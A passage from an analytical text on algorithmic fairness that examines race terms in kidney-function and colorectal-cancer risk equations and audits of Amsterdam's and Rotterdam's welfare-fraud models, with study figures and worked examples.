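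Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in *Inclusive Communities*. For credit cards and car loans, these claims now depend mainly on state law and on whether courts accept the new reading of ECOA. Industry groups therefore asked whether lenders could keep imputing race to check their own results. The CFPB declined to answer in the rule, partly because it has no authority over the other laws. It also warned that adjusting policies to even out results between groups can amount to unconstitutional racial balancing. That objection could apply to a targeted audit that changes coefficients to shrink a gap.

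The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

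## Kidney function and colorectal cancer models with race removed

American hospitals used race for more than twenty years to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some models of colorectal cancer also use it. US lenders, by contrast, may not use race in a credit model. Researchers have fitted these short medical formulas with and without race and checked both versions against patients' actual results, so we can see what happens when an explicit race term is removed.

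### One patient under two equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. Estimates for US adults average 116 for people in their twenties and 75 for those aged 70 or over, according to *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute. A GFR that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. To measure GFR directly, doctors must give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

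Before 2021, most US laboratories used an equation from 2009. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* gives it as

$$141 \times \min(S/\kappa, 1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa, 1)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

Here $S$ is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent $\alpha$, which matters only when creatinine is below $\kappa$, is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The last factor raises a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. The 2021 equation, in the form that NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* prints, has no such factor:

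$$142 \times \min(S/\kappa, 1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa, 1)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

Its $\alpha$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Taking logarithms turns either product into a sum with one term per feature, so both equations are small GAMs, except that the creatinine term also depends slightly on sex.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation without the race factor gives $141 \times (1.4/0.9)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{60} = 54.2$.

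| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 62.8 | 54.2 |
| 2009 with the race factor deleted | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| 2021 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Under the 2009 equation, his recorded race determines whether he falls below 60. Anyone who reads the formula can see the race factor and calculate its effect, so this dependence is not masked.

### Where the error went

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, developed the 2021 equation and tested it against the alternatives. They fitted the creatinine equation to 8,254 people whose GFR earlier studies had measured directly, 31.5% of them Black. They then tested it on 4,050 others, of whom 579 were Black. A plus sign in the table means that the typical estimate was too high, and a minus sign that it was too low:

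| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, others | Difference | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone (2012) | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
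| Both markers, with race (2012) | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.9 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, race factor deleted | −3.4 | +0.6 | 4.0 | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, refitted without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Some hospitals had already deleted the race factor without refitting the equation. This didn't change other patients' estimates, but it made those for Black patients 7.1 too low. Refitting the equation shifted about half of this error onto everyone else, but the difference in error between the groups stayed at 7.6, more than twice what it had been with race included. Inker and colleagues also refitted the equation while varying the weight of Black participants from 0 to 100% of the development data, which changed each group's error but not the difference between them. A developer whose equation gives the same estimate to everyone of the same age, sex and creatinine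 level can only choose how to divide the error between the groups.

The old factor was also inaccurate, because it was too high for the test data. A rough calculation from the table suggests that a factor of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same median error. Inker and colleagues cite a study of African Europeans that argued for a lower factor than the American one. A race coefficient depends on who took part in the studies used to estimate it, so it may not hold for other populations.

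As in the COMPAS dispute, the conclusion depends on the measure. Removing race made the creatinine equation less equal in median error but more equal in the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. On the second measure, a gap of 4.4 percentage points against Black patients became one of 0.7 points in their favour. Most of that change came from worse estimates for everyone else, whose share fell from 89.5% to 86.5%. The rise for Black patients, from 85.1% to 87.2%, could be due to chance.

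When the race factor was removed, its effect turned almost entirely into error, and little of it remained as hidden dependence through the other coefficients. Age picked up some of the effect because Black participants in the development data were 8.5 years older on average, which made age a weak proxy for race. Without the race factor, the age coefficient went from −0.0071 to −0.0062 on the log scale, a smaller estimated decline per year. The formula from the constructed example, applied to age alone, predicts −0.0059. Over 8.5 years, the change in the age coefficient raises the estimate by less than 1%, compared with the 15.9% that the race factor had added.

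### What a second marker does

Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that the kidneys also filter. The equation that uses it alone never had a race term, and its median errors for the two groups are within a point of each other. But its individual estimates are less reliable, with only 84.6% of Black participants' estimates falling within 30% of their measured GFR. The 2021 equation that combines the two markers does better. It puts about 90% of each group within 30%, and the difference in median error falls from 7.6 to 3.0.

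This is because adding cystatin C to the equation shrinks the exponent on high creatinine from −1.200 to −0.544, so a group difference in creatinine unrelated to kidney function affects the estimate less than half as much. The race factor in the older two-marker equation was also only 1.080. If the 60-year-old's cystatin C were 1.2 milligrams per litre, his estimate would be 61.3 whatever his race, just above the cutoff for kidney disease.

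Adding features had the opposite effect in the constructed example because the added features gave information about group membership but not about risk. Cystatin C gives information about kidney function and, at a given GFR, almost none about race. Counting features is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

A companion study by Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, using both genetic ancestry markers and reported race. According to the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, dropping race from the creatinine equations made them less accurate even after Hsu's team allowed for other influences on creatinine. In equations using cystatin C, race did not affect accuracy.

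According to ADLM's *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended that all laboratories adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately and that national efforts make cystatin C testing routine. Adopting the equation is much easier. NIDDK notes that clinics do not routinely measure cystatin C, and it expects the creatinine-only equation, which has a larger difference between groups, to become the most widely used. The European laboratory federation instead kept the 2009 equation without reporting separate values for Black people, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. In Inker's American test data, that version had the largest error for Black patients, although the error may be smaller among Black Europeans.

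### Diagnoses and places on the transplant list

Inker and colleagues applied the equations to a national health survey from 1999 to 2002 and scaled the results to the 2019 population. Replacing the 2009 equation with the 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 4.6 to 5.2 million and lowered the estimate for all other adults from 25.2 to 22.0 million. Using both markers gave estimates of 4.4 and 23.7 million, closer to those from the 2009 equation.

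A Black patient whose estimated GFR newly falls below 60 may get treatment earlier, or may get an unnecessary diagnosis and lose access to drugs that doctors avoid at low GFR. The roughly three million non-Black patients who no longer count as ill risk a missed diagnosis or a drug their kidneys cannot handle. Public debate has mostly concerned the first group, but the second is about five times as large.

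NIDDK warns that the creatinine-only equation also appears to understate the difference between Black and White Americans in the risk of kidney failure and death. This is probably because Black patients' kidneys now tend to be healthier than estimated, so their risk looks closer to that of White patients with the same estimate. Because the formula has no race term, researchers who rely on it could underrate a real inequality.

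Transplant candidates who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time when their GFR falls to 20. A 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 has an estimated GFR of 21.5 under the 2009 equation and 19.7 under the 2021 one, so the race factor alone would have kept him from accumulating waiting time.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function on 27 July 2022, according to a presentation by SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to identify Black candidates whose estimate was above 20 with the race factor but would have been 20 or less without it, and to backdate their waiting time. Hospitals had a year to check their whole lists, and an OPTN policy notice (2025) still requires them to assess every candidate.

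The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes a national evaluation that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in March 2026. According to HealthDay, it covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, hospitals had credited about 21,000 Black candidates with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then levelled off. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the rate rose both for people who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined after.

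The rate for other patients did not change significantly, which a commentator on the study took to suggest that the policy had harmed nobody. That is probably too generous, because a kidney given to one candidate cannot go to another. Transplants were increasing overall during these years, which could have hidden a small loss spread over a much larger group.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had no earlier test to correct, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys had failed, and others lacked the paperwork. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible Black patients on one hospital's list, 104 had no copy of the old laboratory results and only 109 received credit.

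Still, this remedy was possible because the race effect was an explicit factor in the equation. A hospital with a patient's old creatinine result could divide out that factor and find the date the patient should have qualified. If small distortions in several correlated features had caused the same delay, nobody could have worked out whom it had affected or by how much.

### Four models of cancer recurrence

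Researchers in the kidney studies could measure GFR directly to see which estimate was closer, but a cancer model predicts a future event, and race may stand in for many unrecorded circumstances. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model should include race. Their data covered 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

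All four of their models used the same clinical facts, such as the stage of the cancer and the number of affected lymph nodes. One left out race and ethnicity. Another added them, along with an interaction with stage. A third let race and ethnicity interact with every feature, and the last fitted a separate model to each group. Doctors would use the predictions to decide who needs intensive monitoring, so the researchers set a low threshold and flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. The false negative rate here is the share of recurrences that a model failed to flag:

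| False negative rate | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race omitted | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.9 points |
| Race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.6 points |
| Race interacts with everything | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 2.6 points |
| Separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 1.2 points |

Without race, the model missed about four times as many recurrences among Hispanic patients as among White patients, relative to their number. Including race lowered the miss rate for every minority group and more than doubled it for White patients. The overall rate rose only from 7.2% to 7.3%, and each model missed about 34 recurrences. Adding race shifted roughly ten of these misses from minority patients to White patients.

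The improvement for Black patients, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to only one person, and the improvement for Asian and Pacific Islander patients amounts to about five. These improvements also came with more unnecessary monitoring for the minority groups. Among Asian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer did not return, the share flagged rose from 64% to 82%.

Calibration gives clearer support for including race. Khor and colleagues measured it with a slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. The model without race had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, so it overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. The overall slope alone would not have revealed this error. Including race brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

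More elaborate use of race made the models worse in other ways. With interactions between race and every feature, the overall slope fell to 0.83 and the slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients fell to 0.58, a sign that the model had fitted noise. That group had only about 60 recurrences from which to estimate a full set of coefficients. Sparse GAMs had raised the loss for some small groups by leaving out features, whereas the problem here was too many terms.

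Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients. It improved calibration, but not everything they measured. Adding race lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients and slightly for the other two minority groups, so the groups became more equal partly because the best-served group lost accuracy. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against needless monitoring. Net benefit was higher without race for White and Black patients, and higher with race for the other two groups. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit than using any of the four models.

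### When family history means less for one group

A race term can also compensate for features that work differently across groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen early. The 77,836 adults they followed were recruited mainly at community health centres in the southeastern United States, and 69% were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often.

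Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of colorectal cancer within ten years by 74%. Among Black participants it made no difference, with an odds ratio of 0.98. A model without race had to give everyone the same coefficient and settled on 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. It also predicted too little risk for Black participants as a whole. Zink and colleagues then added race and an interaction between race and family history:

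| Odds relative to a White participant with no reported family history | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| No reported family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Reported family history | 1.80 | 1.40 |

These terms made the predictions better calibrated for both groups. The AUC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, but the terms changed who would be screened first. Black participants made up 74% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, up from 66%.

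Zink and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to family histories that are missing from Black participants' records, but missing histories alone cannot explain it. Suppose every reported history is genuine and multiplies risk by 1.74 in both groups. If a share $h$ of the people without a reported history actually have one, the measured ratio falls to $1.74/(1+0.74h)$. For the ratio to fall even to 1.29, the top of the 95% interval for Black participants, $h$ would have to be 47%. False reports, such as a relative's other cancer remembered as colorectal, would weaken the ratio much faster, and the researchers do allow for several kinds of misreporting. The adjustment improves prediction whatever the cause, but a clinic that wanted to fix the data would need to know which kinds of errors it contains.

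The table also shows that a Black patient who knows for certain that her father had colorectal cancer gets a lower predicted risk than a White patient with the same history, because other Black participants' reports were less informative. Although the adjusted model is more accurate on average, it probably underestimates her risk.

An additive race term would not have revealed any of this. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of growths that can precede cancer, the estimated effect of race in the model for all patients was close to zero (odds ratio 1.08, interval 0.75 to 1.54). But when the researchers selected features separately for African Americans and European Americans, the two models shared only age and years of smoking, and family history appeared only in the European American model. Chance may account for part of that difference, since selected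 features can change from one sample to the next, as they did in the mortgage simulation. Still, the near-zero race term did not show that the same coefficients suited both groups.

### The dispute over race in clinical formulas

Critics of race terms argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's biology. NIDDK gives this reason for dropping the race factor from kidney estimates in its guidance on accuracy, last reviewed in May 2025, which states that race "does not reliably account for genetic diversity". Inker and colleagues add that such terms ignore the variety within each group and may contribute to systemic racism in medicine. The 2009 equation also required classifying each patient as either Black or not Black. If the 60-year-old in the first example had one Black parent, his estimate would have been 54 or 63, depending on which category someone chose.

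A printed coefficient can also make a weak finding look like a fact. The kidney adjustment dates from 1999 and rested partly on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It delayed transplants for two decades. This is a strong argument against that factor, but it doesn't show that the right factor was 1, meaning no adjustment. Both Inker's and Hsu's teams found that creatinine equations fit Black Americans differently, whatever the explanation.

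Defenders answer that including race in a model need not be a claim about biology. Khor and colleagues treat race as a marker for the effects of unequal conditions on health, and argue that ignoring those effects can deprive minority patients of care. Zink and colleagues treat it partly as a marker for the quality of the records. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on simplification, group membership similarly becomes informative because a model lacks better features. It is not always possible to fix this by finding those features. When Zink's team added education, household income and health insurance to the model, family history still predicted cancer better for White participants.

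Zink and colleagues also say that a race term can do harm if it overfits, as the interactions in the recurrence models did, or if the outcome data are biased. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in Black patients who have it, a model with a race term will predict lower risk for Black patients, which will steer them away from treatment. The harm also depends on the direction of the term's effect. The kidney factor made Black patients look healthier and kept them off the transplant list, whereas the terms in the colorectal models make them look sicker and send more of them for tests.

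KFF's November brief, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have stopped using race terms. Even for kidney function, health systems differ in how far they have adopted the 2021 equation, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions as well.

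If a patient's kidney function is estimated too low, they may get too little of a drug or none, and if it is estimated too high, the drug can build up to a dangerous level. The creatinine-only equation makes underestimates more likely for Black patients and overestimates more likely for everyone else. NIDDK therefore recommends using both creatinine and cystatin C when an estimate is close to a value that would change the dose. With cystatin C, doctors can drop race and still estimate kidney function more accurately than the 2009 equation did. Neither colorectal study identified a measurement that could replace race in the same way, so removing race still makes those models worse, and in Khor's data this mostly affected minority patients, whose recurrences were missed more often.

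## Amsterdam's welfare check: a deployed additive model with 15 features

Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), selected welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation. The city excluded nationality, gender and age from the model before it scored any live applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists and the city compared the model's errors across groups, and how the differences changed direction in a live pilot.

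### Fifteen features and a threshold

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a higher share of cases.

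The 15 features included whether applicants had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets, and how many addresses they had on file. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, also lists information about income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They first considered more features, but shortened the list and dropped age after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council still opposed the project and asked the city to stop it in March 2022.

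The designers knew that leaving out sensitive attributes might not be enough. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that outcomes often stay skewed after developers remove a sensitive feature, and it names zip code and income level as possible proxies. Smart Check used income, which is hard to avoid when eligibility for a benefit depends on it.

The EBM learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. The model gave each new application a risk score and flagged it if the score was above 0.56, which means that the intercept and the contributions from the curves added up to more than about 0.24 in log-odds.

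### The first audit

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these rates for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
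| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Nationality was not an input, so the 18-point gap in selection rates must have come through the other features. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures disagree because the groups' recorded outcomes differ. The rates in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants merited investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so these applicants included a far higher share of problem cases than the city usually saw.

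The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

### Why the city counted wrongful flags among all applicants

The city decided to equalise the measure in the table's last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the harm of investigations without cause evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficient the model's predictions were rather than the model's overall impact on vulnerable groups.

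The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because it requires knowing only which of the flagged people had done nothing wrong. The false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong as well.

However, equal shares can still leave unequal risks for people who have done nothing wrong. If $p$ is the proportion of a group that merits investigation, then

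$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

If the false positive share were 15% in both groups, meaning that 15% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, the proportions from the audit would give a false positive rate of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. The rate is higher for non-Dutch applicants because a smaller proportion of them are blameless, so each blameless applicant is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

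### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the differences by nationality, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation.

A common way to set such weights is to divide the number of cases one would expect if nationality and label were unrelated by the actual number. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, in which 45% of Western and 65% of non-Western cases are investigation-worthy:

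| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 318 | 1.18 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 282 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 212 | 0.82 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 188 | 1.34 |

With these weights, 53% of each group counts as investigation-worthy. Suppose that non-Western applicants have more addresses on file, but that the number of addresses does not predict the label within either nationality group. An EBM trained without the weights would learn a rising curve for addresses, because they act as a proxy for nationality, while one trained with the weights would learn a flat curve. If addresses did predict the label within both groups, the curve would still rise even with the weights, and the group with more addresses would get higher scores on average.

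When the city tested the reweighted model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Equalising wrongful flags between the nationality groups meant flagging non-Dutch applicants more cautiously, although flags in that group were already more often correct. When groups differ in the share of people who merit investigation, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure, but a more accurate one can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. Even in Amsterdam, flagging fewer non-Dutch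 applicants would bring both the selection rates and the false positive shares closer together.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against groups such as women with a migration background. The audit compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so it could not test for this.

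### The pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023, while the register describes it as running from April to July and gives September as the end date. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
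| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The 22% figure comes without a margin of error, and its reliability depends on how common wrongful flags were. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

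The pilot also failed to make screening more efficient. Investigations mostly increased, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to merit investigation than those caseworkers had selected. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is consistent with the makeup of the training data. If about half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

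Rutger Groot Wassink, then responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups "more equally" on almost all sensitive characteristics.

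### What the shape functions could have shown

A reader could use Smart Check's curves to see how a different address or more savings changed the score, and to spot odd jumps that pointed to data errors. Comparing the curves before and after reweighting could also show which features had lost influence and had therefore probably acted as proxies for nationality. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, and they built a hypothetical applicant to see how the model would score her.

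The model had no curve for gender or nationality. As with the address curve in the loan model, an auditor could not calculate a gap between groups from the curves alone. The curves also could not show whether staff had labelled past cases correctly or who would apply in 2023.

The city and the journalists found the disparities only when they compared outcomes by group. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The tests divided applicants in eight ways by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. They covered both versions of the model and three datasets: the original training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot. The city could run these tests because it held data on nationality and gender that the model did not use.

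### Why the cause of the reversal is unclear

The results don't show that 15 features were too few, because the city did not publish a comparison with a denser EBM trained on the same cases. In the constructed example, a model without the group marker reproduced more of the gap as it gained features, so adding features might have made Smart Check's first result worse. To test this, a researcher could fit EBMs of several sizes to the same past investigations, set each to flag the same share of applicants, and compare the gaps.

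The labels may have contributed to the disparities, since the model learned from decisions by staff who made mistakes. But it did not simply copy the caseworkers' pattern, because the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often, while caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. Staff also decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong. If they judged some applications more strictly than in the earlier test, the measured bias could have changed even if the model treated everyone as before.

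The applicants may also have changed, but a lower rate of problem cases would not be enough to explain the reversal. In the earlier example, equal shares went with false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. At those rates, if only 7% of each group merited investigation, the false positive shares would be 26% and 35%, and non-Dutch applicants would again be worse off. The false positive rates themselves would have to change for the difference to reverse, perhaps because different kinds of people applied or because staff used different standards.

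Finding the cause is harder because the city could not recreate the original split between training and test data. When it re-ran the reweighted model, the results also differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they supported the same conclusions. Accounts of the pilot differ as well. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving no parallel decisions to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

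### Rotterdam's model with 315 inputs

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines an earlier model from Rotterdam that used 315 inputs, compared with 15 in Amsterdam's. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and it investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The inputs included age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 variables on language. They did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to an account of the investigation on the Pulitzer Center website.

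The journalists could see from the list of inputs that the model used gender and language, and from a ranking of the inputs that age was the most important, with nearly three times the importance of the next one. The code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high-risk people, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* recounts that officials also accidentally sent the journalists the training data, inside the source code of some charts. Only 52 people in these data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore had very little evidence about young people, even though it relied most on age.

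van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories. The list of inputs did give good reason for concern, but it could not show whether being a woman raised or lowered the score, or by how much. The model combined 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, so it had no separate curve for each feature, and the journalists had to find these effects by experiment.

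They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. They used the same method for other traits, and compared the results with the differences between actual groups:

| | Comparing actual groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Parents' over-representation in the riskiest tenth | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
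| Chance of a flag after not passing the Dutch language requirement, relative to passing | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

Most of the parents' over-representation came from other traits that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. With gender, other traits partly offset the direct effect. In a dataset that the journalists generated to resemble the real one, these traits offset it so much that men were slightly more likely to be flagged overall, even though changing a person's gender to female still raised the score. An auditor who compared only the groups' overall rates could therefore have missed the model's direct dependence on gender.

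The journalists found more than 130 rules across the model linking one variable's values to another's. They changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, because a real person with poor Dutch would differ on several of them at once. In this test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with strong Dutch. In a dense model like this, the effect of any single language variable can greatly understate the overall effect of language.

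The same experiment would have found nothing in Smart Check, because gender was not an input. The journalists could not repeat Amsterdam's comparison of wrongful flags for Rotterdam's model, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations. They could show that the model gave women higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether it wrongly flagged women more often.

Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that the algorithm did not process age, but the journalists found that age was its most important input. The entry also states that the city gave up on an improved version because it could not rule out that information such as language skills was related to nationality or origin.
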